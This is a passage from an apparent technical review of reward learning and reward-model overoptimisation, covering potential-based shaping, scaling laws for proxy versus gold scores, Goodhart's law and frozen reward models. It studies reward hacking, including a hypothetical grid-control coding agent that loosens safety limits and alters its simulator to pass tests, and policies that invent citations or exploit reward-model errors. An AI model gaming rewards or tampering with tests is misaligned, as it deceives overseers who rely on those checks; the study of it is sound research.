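If the potential rises by 3 with each position in the row, a step forward adds a bonus of 3 and a step back subtracts 3, so going back and forth gives a total reward of −2, as it did without the bonus. When γ is 1, the bonuses along any route add up to the potential at the end minus the potential at the start. The total bonus is therefore the same for every route between the same two states, and it is zero for a loop.

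The result also holds with discounting. The bonus lowers the long-run value of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action stays the best. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change to the reward, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number, can make a worse policy look best in some environment.

A good choice for Φ is an estimate of V, the same quantity that causes the problem in the three-state example. The table shows the agent's earnings per step in that example under four rewards, with M = 20 and a 1/50 chance of leaving.

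| Reward used in training | Staying at the intermediate state | Going round the cycle |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | −1 | 0.37 |
| True reward, except for a payment of 1 at the intermediate state | 1 | 0.40 |
| Value in place of reward | 18.27 | 0.73 |
| True reward plus the change in value at each step | −1 | 0.37 |

Potential-based shaping and a conflated reward both use the person's beliefs about what leads to what. Shaping gives the agent a bonus for moving to a better state and subtracts it when the agent moves to a worse one, so an agent that stays where it is gets no bonus, however promising its position. A conflated reward gives the bonus again at every step the agent spends in a promising position, so the agent can gain by staying one step short of the goal.

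Potential-based shaping is guaranteed not to change which policy is best, but it may do little to speed up learning. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compared it with ordinary shaping on a humanoid robot. The potential-based version sped up learning only marginally, although its results depended much less on the size of the bonuses. The developer also has to build the bonus as a difference of potentials, which fitting a reward model to people's choices in the standard way does not automatically produce.

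### Mistaking advantage for reward

Some fitted reward models may nevertheless have nearly the right form. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, asked what the standard fit returns if people choose by regret. It returns an estimate of the optimal advantage,

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

where Q(s, a) is the return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. The advantage is 0 for the best action in every state and negative for any other.

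An agent that treats the exact advantage as its reward still ends up with the best policy, because the advantages of a sequence of actions can't total more than 0, and they total 0 only if the agent takes the best action every time. In the three-state example, each step of the cycle has an advantage of 0 on average, while staying at the intermediate state has an advantage of about −1.37. Knox and colleagues show that using the advantage as the reward is the same as using Ng and colleagues' shaping with V as the potential.

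This result is compatible with the theorem that the fit returns value, because both describe the same choices. When both steps start from state s, subtracting V(s) from both scores leaves the difference between them unchanged, so the choices are consistent with either reading. The fitted score depends on what the reward model can represent. Marklund and colleagues fit a score for each state, which has to include the state's value, while Knox and colleagues fit a score for each action in each state, which can represent how much worse that action is than the best one.

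Real fits only approximate the advantage, so the missing zero point matters. If every fitted score is slightly too high, each extra step adds to the total and the agent may never finish its task. If every score is too low, the agent may end the task as soon as it can, even badly. Knox and colleagues tested this on 90 small grid environments, using simulated choices that followed the regret model. They compared an agent that maximised the total of its fitted scores with one that took the highest-scoring action at each step. The two performed differently in 75 of 1,080 runs. In 73 of those, the researchers could correctly predict which agent would do better by checking whether some loop had a positive total score.

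A partial remedy is to include comparisons in which the task has already ended and nothing more happens. The reward there is known to be 0, which anchors the other scores. This brought the best score in each state closer to 0, but not exactly to it. One benefit of using the fitted advantage as a reward was that a standard learning algorithm needed less practice with it than with the true reward.

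Chatbot training mostly avoids the loops for another reason. According to Knox and colleagues, developers usually treat each reply as a complete task, even in a long conversation, and train the policy to maximise the score of that reply alone. If the scores are advantages, choosing the highest-scoring reply is correct. A policy trained this way cannot gain by dragging out a conversation to collect more points. A developer who wanted the chatbot to learn from long-term results might think it natural to add up the same scores over a conversation, but doing so would remove this protection.

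### Separating goals from beliefs

Even when a reward model scores one reply at a time, its scores can be wrong because the people who made the choices misjudged what would follow. Marklund and Van Roy illustrate this with a robot that is meant to reach a treasure on a grid. A person who believes that the left edge connects to the right edge may prefer the robot to walk left, away from the treasure. If the robot knows that the edges do not connect and assumes the person knows this too, it will infer that the person wants it at the left edge.

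To fix this, they fit two functions at once, a reward r and a value V, so that the mistaken belief ends up in V. They tested the method on two simulated people who wanted a robot to reach the same corner of a five-by-five grid. One of them wrongly thought the robot could pass through the walls. The two made different choices, but the method recovered the same reward from both. It took roughly 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to a tenth of the range between the lowest and highest reward. Learning was much slower when the values were larger, because the values obscured the rewards.

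The simulated people chose by exactly the formula that the method assumes, which real people may not do. *Models of human preference* had found that regret describes human preferences better than partial return does, and these experiments did not test the bootstrapped return on human choices. Developers also have practical reasons to keep partial return, the standard model. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) notes that learning a reward with it is simpler and that a large body of research already builds on it.

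Comparing clips that end in the same state speeds up the two-function fit, because the end values cancel and leave only the rewards. This is difficult to arrange for a chatbot, because people usually compare two replies to the same prompt, and each reply leads to a different future. Their choice depends only on the sum of the immediate reward and the anticipated value, so no number of such choices can show how much each contributed to a reply's appeal. To separate the two, a developer would need evidence of what happened after people read the replies.

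## What happens when a fixed reward model is optimised hard

A reward model can predict people's choices between ordinary replies quite well and still overrate a few unusual ones. Training searches for replies with high scores, so a harder search finds more of the overrated ones. Gao and colleagues measured how much this harms reply quality when the reward model stays fixed.

### The gold-model experiment

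Their gold model had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), and their proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion. A policy wrote pairs of responses to a wide range of instructions, and in each pair the response with the higher gold score counted as preferred. This gave 100,000 comparisons, of which the researchers kept a tenth for testing. They shifted the gold scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, and scaled them to have a standard deviation of 1.

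They optimised against each proxy in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with PPO, mostly without a KL penalty. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n responses to a prompt and the proxy's highest-scoring one becomes the answer. The policy's own probabilities stay the same, but the selection makes high-scoring answers more common, and the divergence from the starting policy is

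KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

If a response has a higher proxy score than a share u of the responses the policy might write, picking the best of n makes it n·uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely as before. KL is the average logarithm of this ratio over the selected responses, which is log n plus n − 1 times the average of log u. That average is −1/n, so the KL is log n − (n − 1)/n. This doesn't depend on what the responses contain or how good the proxy is, provided no two responses tie. The KL is 1.4 nats for the best of 10 and 5.9 nats for the best of 1,000.

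### Two laws for the gold score

Gao and colleagues wrote d for √KL and found that these formulas fitted the average gain in gold score:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α mostly sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how quickly the gain erodes. Both have to be fitted, and their values differ between the two methods.

For best-of-n, the slope of the curve is α − 2βd. The gain peaks at α²/4β when d = α/2β, and falls back to zero at d = α/β, which is twice the peak distance and four times the KL. For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, so the gain peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1). It falls back to zero at e times that distance, or about 7.4 times the KL.

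Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25 in the best-of-n law. These values are only an illustration.

| Responses per prompt (n) | KL (nats) | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 0 |

The first ten responses give most of the gain. Going from 147 to 60,000 responses takes about 400 times as much sampling and loses a third of the gain.

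Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, then tested it up to n = 60,000. It predicted the new results well, which is better evidence for the formula than a good fit to the results used to choose it. The formula for reinforcement learning must be wrong very close to the start of optimisation, where its slope is infinite. Neither formula described the proxy's own score satisfactorily.

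### What moves the peak

Larger proxies allowed higher gold scores. As their size increased, β fell smoothly for both methods, and a single α fitted every size for reinforcement learning. In the example above, halving β to 0.125 would double the maximum gain and move the peak from 4 nats to 16, further than anyone is likely to go with best-of-n.

More comparisons also helped, but only above a threshold of about 2,000, below which proxies barely beat chance. Guessing gives a loss of 0.693 on the test comparisons, and one pass through 2,000 comparisons gave 0.686. Repeating those comparisons helped much less than adding new ones. Four passes through the same 2,000 gave 0.684, while one pass through 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655. Larger proxies did not reach the threshold much sooner, but some of Gao and colleagues' unpublished results contradicted this finding, so they warn that the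 threshold may be peculiar to their set-up.

A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation against the proxy than one with 1.2 billion, since its responses were better to begin with. Both peaked at almost the same KL, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores, even though a more capable policy might be expected to exploit the proxy's errors sooner. The researchers tried only these two sizes.

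Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning made the policy settle closer to its starting point, but it did not improve the gold score at any given KL divergence from that point. The penalty worked like early stopping, although Gao and colleagues suspect that this result depends on their training settings.

Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same gold score. The two methods looked more alike when compared by proxy score, though reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak. A KL limit that suits one method may therefore be far too loose or too strict for another.

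### People in place of the gold model

The decline in these experiments is in the score of another reward model, the gold model. It and the proxies all came from the GPT-3 family, so they may share mistakes. If the gold model and a proxy both overrate the same kind of response, training will produce more of it and the gold score will keep rising, even if people have begun to dislike the results. Gao and colleagues say their findings might not transfer to real settings, partly because the reward models are correlated. They also note that human labellers sometimes choose an option that only appears to be what they want, which an experiment without people cannot measure.

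One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of ten responses by proxy score was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was about a tornado and had a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 described a pothole as a structural weakness that lets water in, and had a gold score of 0.55. The pothole is a better answer than the sponge by the experiment's standard, though few people would agree. Results for single prompts are much noisier than the averages, so this example shows only that the gold score can be wrong.

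Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, used human ratings as the truth. They took summaries, translations and stories that several people had rated, and treated one person's ratings, or scores from the language model GPT-4o, as the proxy. They then gave more weight to items with high proxy scores and calculated how far the other people's average rating rose. For small changes they derived

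gain ≈ A√KL + B·KL

This formula has the same shape as the best-of-n law, with A in place of α and B in place of −β. Choi and colleagues estimated A and B from 30% of the items, and predicted the gain on the rest more accurately than with A alone. But they checked the formula only up to 0.10 nats, and picking the better of two responses reaches 0.19 nats, so human ratings support the shape of the curve only near its start. They also say that a negative B does not predict an eventual fall.

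In another study, harm appeared at a very small KL. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a model on legal questions and checked its accuracy directly. Between the 15th and 45th training steps, the proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09 while accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% to 33%, all at a KL below 0.01 nats. With so few questions, part of that fall could be chance. A comparison on 320 questions before and after training gives stronger evidence, as the model went from right to wrong on 141 and from wrong to right on only 4. Its answers had become longer, with more citations and legal jargon. The KL values at Gao and colleagues' peaks therefore cannot be used as safe limits for other tasks and rewards.

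### Why noise alone cannot turn the curve

Random error explains part of the gap between proxy and gold scores. Suppose the proxy score P is the true score X plus independent noise Z, and that both are normally distributed with an average of zero. The best prediction of X from P is then a straight line with slope Cov(X, P)/Var(P). Since the noise is unrelated to X, Cov(X, P) is just Var(X), which gives

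E[X | P = p] = p × Var(X) / [Var(X) + Var(Z)]

If the noise varies as much as the true score, the fraction is one half. Responses with a proxy score of 4 then have a true score of 2 on average, and those with a proxy score of 8 have a true score of 4, because part of a high proxy score is probably luck.

Each response is worse than its score suggests, and the gap grows as the scores rise, but the response scoring 8 is still better than the one scoring 4. With this kind of error, optimising harder always improves the true score. Gao and colleagues therefore conclude that either a different kind of noise or some other failure must cause their curves to turn down.

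### Four ways a measure can fail as a target

The economist Charles Goodhart remarked in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. The familiar version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (2025) credits Keith Hoskin with reformulating the remark and Marilyn Strathern with popularising it.

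David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided Goodhart's law into four types in 2018. The noise just described produces the regressional type. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone and describes this type as the easiest to deal with, because a developer who knows how noisy the proxy is can discount high scores.

Extremal failure occurs when optimisation pushes outputs outside the range in which the proxy matched the goal. Suppose an answer of L hundred words has a true quality of 2L − L²/2, and a reward model was trained only on answers of about 100 words, where quality rises at a rate of about 1 per hundred words. If the model extrapolates this trend in a straight line, it gives an answer a score of L + 0.5, which equals the true quality at 100 words. At 200 words, the true quality peaks at 2 and the proxy score is 2.5. At 400 words, the true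 quality is zero and the proxy score is 4.5. Gao and colleagues expect failures of this type to account for most of the decline they measured, and have seen optimised policies write very long answers where people would prefer short ones.

In causal failure, the proxy is correlated with the goal but does not cause it. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) explains that changing one may then fail to change the other. For example, informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer does not make it informative. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, causal failure would look much like noise, since the proxy score would rise without a matching rise in the gold score.

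Adversarial failure requires a person or system to game the proxy deliberately. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this, and warned that their scaling laws might not hold for stronger ones.

### Rare errors and large errors

The size of the rarest errors also matters. An error is heavy-tailed if the chance that it exceeds t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function as t grows. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) studied a proxy equal to the goal plus an error. Normally distributed errors did little harm. When the errors were heavy-tailed, following a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, proxy score and true value were negatively correlated among the top-scoring items.

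Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL penalty cannot rule out this problem. Suppose the chance that the reward model's error on a response exceeds t is 1/t³, for any t above 1. One response in a million then has an error above 100, and those errors average 150. A policy that writes such responses 1% of the time raises its average score by about 1.5, at a KL of about 0.08 nats. If it instead writes responses with errors above 1,000 one time in a thousand, the average rises by about the same amount, but the KL falls to about 0.013 nats. By writing responses with even larger errors even less often, a policy can get the same increase at a KL arbitrarily close to zero, without any improvement in its responses. If the errors were normally distributed, a KL of 0.013 nats could raise the average error by at most 0.16 standard deviations.

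Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The scores mostly looked close to normally distributed, including those of 16,000 responses from a chatbot. They also searched for word sequences with extreme scores. Using the best one they found 1% of the time would increase a policy's KL divergence by more than 13 nats and raise its average reward by less than 0.03. The search covered only a tiny part of possible text, so it cannot rule out worse cases.

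Kwa and colleagues also proved that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, relaxing the KL penalty lets true quality rise without limit. But Gao and colleagues' gold scores fell. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors depend on quality, so that the responses a proxy overrates most are also bad ones. They say OpenAI's reward models may instead have had heavier tails than the open ones.

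A small example shows that dependence is enough. Suppose 10% of a policy's responses are good, with a true score and a proxy score of 1. One in 1,000 is flawed in a way the proxy rewards, with a true score of −1 and a proxy score of 2. All the others score 0 on both. Best-of-n sampling then gives these averages:

| n | Good response picked | Flawed response picked | Average proxy score | Average true score |
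|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.1% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 65% | 1% | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| 40 | 95% | 4% | 1.03 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 90% | 10% | 1.10 | 0.81 |
| 1,000 | 37% | 63% | 1.63 | −0.26 |

No error in this example is larger than 3. The true score rises while the search mostly finds good responses, and falls once the search starts finding flawed ones. A developer who checked the proxy on the policy's ordinary responses would find a correlation of 0.95 with the true score, and a sample of a few hundred might contain no flawed responses.

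### How comparisons limit the gain

Gao and colleagues found no clean law for how the gain depends on the amount of data. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes one in which the best achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the largest KL allowed. The smaller of log M and K therefore limits the gain.

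Their model treats the true scores of possible responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each response is a candidate answer to a given prompt with probability p. They prove that no policy can gain more than

σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The limit from K follows from the shape of the normal distribution. Raising its average by g through a simple shift takes g²/2σ² nats, and no other change that raises the average as much takes fewer. With K nats, g can therefore be at most σ√(2K). The first coefficient in Choi and colleagues' formula is √2 times the standard deviation of the true score times the proxy's correlation with it, so a proxy with a correlation of 1 would reach this limit.

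The data limit the policy's gain because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are candidates for a given prompt. The data contain no information about any other response, so the policy can do no better than pick the best of those 2pM. The best of N independent normal draws is at most about σ√(2 log N) above average. To show that a policy can come close to this limit, Aouad and colleagues compare every pair among about √(2M) responses, which gives a complete ranking of them. For large M, the gain from picking the top candidate is smaller than the limit by a factor of about √2.

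Because of the logarithm, each further increase in the maximum gain takes more data than the last. With σ and p both equal to 1, the gain is at most 3.8 with 600 comparisons and at most 5.2 with 300,000, so 500 times the data raises the maximum by about 37%.

Aouad and colleagues tested the data half of the law with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold score it reached on 128 new prompts when choosing among up to 8,192 responses. For the smallest proxy, √log M and log M fitted almost equally well, explaining 99.2% and 99.0% of the variation in these peak scores. √log M fitted the larger proxies better. When random noise changed about a third of the labels, log M fitted the smallest proxy slightly better. Growth in proportion to M or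 √M fitted much worse throughout.

These results support the general shape of the law more than the explanation behind it. In the model, the policy can gain only by picking responses that appeared in the comparisons, but every test response in the experiment was new, so the proxies must have generalised from one response to another. The noisy labels came from a formula, and people may disagree in less regular ways. The paper leaves tests with human preferences to later work.

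The law suggests that developers let K grow like log(pM). A smaller K leaves information in the data unused, and a larger one risks overoptimisation. Ten times as many comparisons would justify raising K by about 2.3 nats, which for best-of-n means sampling about ten times as many responses. The law gives the rate of growth but not the value of K, because no one knows p for a real set of prompts.

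A ceiling on the gain is consistent with the decline Gao and colleagues report. The proof assumes an ideal proxy, which gives each response its expected true score given the data. A response the data say nothing about therefore gets an average score, and any policy's expected true score equals its expected proxy score. A policy trained against this proxy cannot exploit it, so the policy stays at the ceiling once it gets there. A neural network fitted to comparisons may instead give an unfamiliar response a very high score. The ceiling still applies, but the gain can peak below it and then fall.

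### When optimisation is complete

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider an agent that knows its environment and finds the policy with the highest proxy reward. The proxy is fixed in advance and depends only on outcomes.

Marklund and colleagues call an outcome catastrophic if its value is below a threshold set between the values of two outcomes, each produced by a different robot. The first robot is controlled by an untrained neural network and knows nothing about the world or its designer's wishes. It will probably fall over, which is useless but harmless. The second is superintelligent but maximises an arbitrary reward unrelated to those wishes, and may rearrange the world into something no one could live in.

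They then calculate how much information about the designer's wishes a proxy must contain to keep the agent above the threshold:

information ≥ D / a

Here a is the highest chance that a fully informed agent could bring about any one outcome, averaged over possible environments. D is a KL divergence that grows as the arbitrary goal's results get worse compared with the threshold. The formula divides by a because the designer fixes the proxy before anyone knows which outcomes will be possible. If the best outcome is unattainable, the agent moves to the next one on the proxy's ranking, so the ranking has to be right about many outcomes.

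Suppose the threshold is 0.5, an arbitrary goal yields about 0.001, and a is one in a million. D is then about 4 bits, and the proxy needs at least 4 million bits. A recorded choice between two responses supplies at most one bit, so the proxy would need at least 4 million comparisons, about 13 times Aouad and colleagues' largest dataset. Collecting that many would be expensive but possible. If a were one in a billion, the proxy would need at least 4 billion. Marklund and colleagues have far larger numbers in mind, with terabytes needed to specify a single outcome and millions or billions of outcomes to cover. The theorem does not establish which figures apply to a real system.

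Marklund and colleagues describe a coding agent that runs software for an electricity grid and earns reward for having few outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. They compare this to recent reports of AI agents changing the tests meant to check their code. A designer could forbid each trick after discovering it, but could not list them all beforehand.

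They also prove that limited optimisation can help. Some proxy, optimised weakly enough, does better than acting in ignorance, however little information the designer provides, as long as the policies that look equally good to an ignorant agent differ in value. They call this Goldilocks' Law. It fits the rising part of Gao and colleagues' curves but does not establish how much optimisation is too much.

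Marklund and colleagues say their results apply to any objective that current industrial methods produce, but the theorem's conditions are much narrower. Developers usually stop training long before reaching the best possible policy, and they often score a chatbot one reply at a time. Once deployed, a chatbot with frozen parameters is not explicitly maximising anything, and Marklund and colleagues leave open when such systems are safe. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a falling gold score meant worse answers to written instructions, which is far from a catastrophe in the theorem's sense.

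The most doubtful condition is that the true values of different outcomes are independent, so knowing one reveals nothing about another. Marklund and colleagues relax it by grouping similar outcomes that share a value, and argue that just as much information is needed if every outcome in a group is equally attainable. That may hold for small groups of nearly identical outcomes, but it fails for a broad group such as "nobody gets hurt", because an informed agent can almost always bring about some outcome in the group. For such groups, a is close to 1 and only a few bits are needed. The severity of the danger therefore depends on how much of what people want can be captured by broad rules that a reward model can learn, and an experiment with a synthetic gold model cannot measure that.

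## Why a frozen reward model goes stale instead of fading

When food stops following a light, each appearance of the light produces a negative prediction error, and the light loses part of its value. A frozen reward model isn't corrected in this way. Suppose it gives a score of 2 to answers with invented citations, which really deserve −1. A Rescorla–Wagner learner with a learning rate of 0.1 that received the true value of each answer would bring the score below zero after 11 such answers. The frozen model would still give a score of 2 after a million. Its scores don't fade, but they can go stale by becoming a worse guide to the outputs the policy now produces.

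PPO training does produce prediction errors, but they correct only the critic, not the frozen reward model. Suppose the policy starts to invent citations and the reward model gives those responses a score of 2. The critic at first predicts a lower score, so the error is positive and the policy invents more citations, until the critic predicts 2 and the error is zero.

### How a fixed model's errors grow

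Suppose one in 1,000 of the starting policy's replies contains invented citations and has a proxy score of 2, while all other replies have a proxy score and a true score of 0. If each round of training doubles a reply's relative frequency for every point of proxy score, each round makes the replies with invented citations four times as common relative to the rest.

| Round | Replies with invented citations | Average proxy score | Average true score | Average error |
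|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.002 | −0.001 | 0.003 |
| 2 | 1.6% | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 20% | 0.41 | −0.20 | 0.61 |
| 6 | 80% | 1.61 | −0.80 | 2.41 |
| 8 | 98.5% | 1.97 | −0.98 | 2.95 |

The reward model gives each reply the same score in round 8 as in round 0. Its average error is about a thousand times larger by round 8 because the policy now produces mostly replies that the reward model scores incorrectly. With a real reward model, errors on individual replies may also grow, since the policy's replies become less like the ones in the training data.

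If people compare 100 pairs of replies from the starting policy, there is an 82% chance that none of the 200 replies contains an invented citation. After round 4, about 41 of 200 replies would contain one. People could then mark those replies down, but a frozen reward model would not learn from that feedback.

Errors are harder to find when the reward model underrates a good kind of reply than when it overrates a bad one, because training makes the underrated kind rarer and people get fewer chances to notice the mistake. Similarly, an anxious person who leaves a feared situation too early doesn't learn that it is harmless.

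### Feedback gathered only at the start

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues usually collected comparisons between clips throughout training, but to test the effect of timing, they also tried collecting them all at the beginning. A program chose whichever clip had the higher true reward, so the data contained no errors of judgement. The agents still did poorly. In the video game Pong, they sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of events.

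Christiano and colleagues explain that the situations an agent encounters change as it learns, so a reward model fitted to early play captures only part of the true reward. An untrained Pong player presumably loses many more points than it wins, so clips of its play would show clearly that losing a point is bad but include few examples of winning one. The reward model correctly rewarded not losing points, but that was no longer enough once the agent could return every ball.

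The evidence comes from only three runs per Atari game and five per simulated robot task, and the paper describes the Pong behaviour as occasional. But the comparisons were error-free, so more careful judges would not have helped, and the results do show that a reward model can fail through incomplete data alone.

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, trained the reward model and the policy together on nine games. The fullest version used 6,800 comparisons, 500 at the start and the rest spread over training. Because the clips came from the policy's own play, there were gaps even with continuing feedback. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where rewards are hard to find, agents made no progress from comparisons alone, since a policy that never reaches the rewarding parts of a game produces no useful clips for people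 to compare.

Recordings of a skilled human player helped in both games. In Private Eye, however, agents trained with added comparisons did much worse than agents that only imitated the recordings, unless the researchers also used the recordings to generate comparisons. New feedback can correct a reward model only in situations that the policy or a human player has reached.

Marklund and colleagues describe the rewards learned in this study as highly shaped. The shaping could make a frozen version more fragile, because a reward for progress, like a value estimate, may work well only for the policy it was learned from.

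### When freezing was enough

Freezing a reward model can protect a learner if later feedback is corrupt. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) uses seven tasks in which the observed reward has a flaw that an agent could exploit. In one of them, Rocks and Diamonds, the agent should deliver diamonds and not rocks. Pressing a switch changes the observed reward for a rock from −1 to +10, although rocks are still unwanted.

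The paper's main method tries to filter out experience that would teach the agent to exploit the flaw. It forecasts how the policy would develop with and without a new experience, and discards the experience if the policy that includes it would score lower on the agent's current estimate of return. To see how much this filter contributed, the researchers removed it and instead froze the reward model after fitting it to data without any exploits. They then let the policy and its value estimates keep learning from the frozen model's scores.

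In five of the seven tasks, training on the frozen reward model worked as well as training on the true reward. The model had learned about rocks before the switch was available, so pressing the switch didn't affect its scores. An unfrozen model with no filter would have learned that rocks were worth +10. An animal in extinction benefits from updating because the absence of food is accurate information, but updating on a tampered reward would corrupt the reward model too.

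The frozen model failed badly in the game Absent Supervisor, where the shortest path to the goal crosses a forbidden square. During initial training, a supervisor was always present and the agent lost points for crossing. In the full game, the supervisor was present only half the time, though crossing was equally bad either way. The agents' true performance was far below that of agents trained on the true reward, and in nine of ten runs it was lower than the worst of theirs. Their observed reward was also low, so they had not found a way to raise it by cheating. More likely, the reward model gave inaccurate scores because its training had not included the game without a supervisor.

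In another task, which required a simulated four-legged robot to move forward, the frozen reward model was good enough on average, but in one of ten runs the policy exploited its errors. The model predicted a return far above anything the robot could achieve, while the robot's real performance collapsed. A developer who saw only the predicted return would have picked this run as the best. In a third task, watering tomatoes, the observed reward also rose while true performance fell, but Opryshko and colleagues say a comparison with their method would be unfair because their method used extra information about the true state of the game.

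Researchers concluded from their experiments that freezing a reward model is sufficient when the initial data already capture the true reward. That condition was unusually easy to meet in their experiments, because they could collect data with the exploit removed or too hard to find by chance. Freezing would not remove a mistake that was already in the data. If a boat-racing agent's reward model had learned to value collecting boosts for their own sake, the agent could keep circling to collect them.

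### A judge that stayed accurate

*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) reports a case in which a frozen reward model stayed accurate while the policy changed. The policy was a 1.7-billion-parameter language model trained on maths problems. The reward came from a judge built on a 27-billion-parameter model. The judge estimated the probability that an answer was correct without seeing the answer key.

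They calibrated the judge so that about 80% of the answers to which it gave a probability of 0.8 would be right. To do this, they converted its original probability p into a reward r:

r = σ(a ln[p / (1 − p)] + b)

Here σ is the function that the Bradley–Terry formula uses to convert score differences into probabilities. They fitted a and b to 1,024 marked answers from four other language models, then kept both values fixed. a was about 1.04 and b about −0.56, so an original probability of 0.8 became a reward of about 0.71.

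In each of 100 training steps, the policy generated eight answers per problem for 32 problems, or 25,600 answers in total. The researchers marked all of them with the answer key but did not use the marks for training. Throughout the run, the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the share of correct answers. The policy's accuracy on 500 test problems rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, about as much as with the answer key itself as the reward (76.9%).

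A comparison judge also had a fairly steady gap, with an average reward between 0.09 and 0.13 too low. It used the same underlying model and calibration procedure as the main judge but took its probabilities directly from the model's next-token predictions. The main judge was more accurate, but the policy did not learn to inflate either judge's scores. Because both judges were calibrated, the experiment cannot show whether an uncalibrated one would have done worse.

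The task may explain much of the stability, because a maths answer is right or wrong by a standard that doesn't change. The judge was about 16 times the size of the policy, and Agnihotri and Kapoor accept that much of the benefit may have come from a strong judge teaching a weak policy. Training was also short. The policy's answers grew from 837 tokens to 1,056 on average, probably because its working became more careful rather than because it was exploiting the judge, since answers became just as long when the answer key was the reward.

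A flat average reward can also hide rare exploits. Suppose 70% of answers are right and average a reward of 0.88, while wrong answers average 0.11. The overall average reward is then about 0.05 below the true accuracy. If the policy swapped wrong answers making up 1% of the total for other wrong answers that scored 0.9, the gap would shrink by only 0.008 and stay within the reported range. At 3%, it would shrink to about 0.03, which would be noticeable.

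The company that built the judge ran the experiment, which covered only maths and used one training run for each reward. The results are good evidence that staleness is not inevitable over a short run. They provide little evidence about rewards for advice or essays, where there is no answer key to check the reward against.

### When every reply gets the same score

Training can also stall because the reward model gives all of the policy's replies nearly the same score. Agnihotri and Kapoor used group comparisons instead of a critic, so the advantage of answer i is its reward minus the group's average:

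Aᵢ = rᵢ − r̄

If all eight answers get the same score, whether 0.9 or 0.1, every advantage is zero and the reward strengthens none of them. This can happen even when the scores are accurate, so it is different from staleness. It also differs from extinction, because the reward model would still reinforce a better answer if one appeared. The closest parallel is food that arrives exactly as an animal expects, which is still rewarding but produces no further learning.

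Suppose a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0. How often a group of eight gives no signal then depends on how often the policy is right:

| Chance that an answer is right | Variance of the reward | Groups of eight with identical scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0099 | 92% |
| 10% | 0.09 | 43% |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.8% |
| 90% | 0.09 | 43% |
| 99% | 0.0099 | 92% |

In Agnihotri and Kapoor's main experiment, 57% of groups had either eight right answers or eight wrong ones, and these groups gave the policy almost no usable signal. This may be another reason the policy did not exploit the judge, since a weak signal slows down all learning, including learning to exploit the judge.

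Some methods divide each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Scores of 0.90 and 0.91 can then have as much effect as scores of 0.1 and 0.9. This restores the size of the signal, but the policy may learn from tiny errors in the scores. Agnihotri and Kapoor left out the division so that small differences in their judge's scores would have small effects.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, studied this weakening in general. They define reward variance as the variance of the reward model's scores over the outputs that a given policy produces for a prompt. It equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two outputs drawn at random. They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

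variance^(−1/3)

when other factors are equal. If the variance falls from 0.25 to 0.0099, as it does in the table when the policy improves from 50% to 99%, this minimum time roughly triples. The result applies to the true reward as well as the proxy, and it holds however accurate the reward model is.

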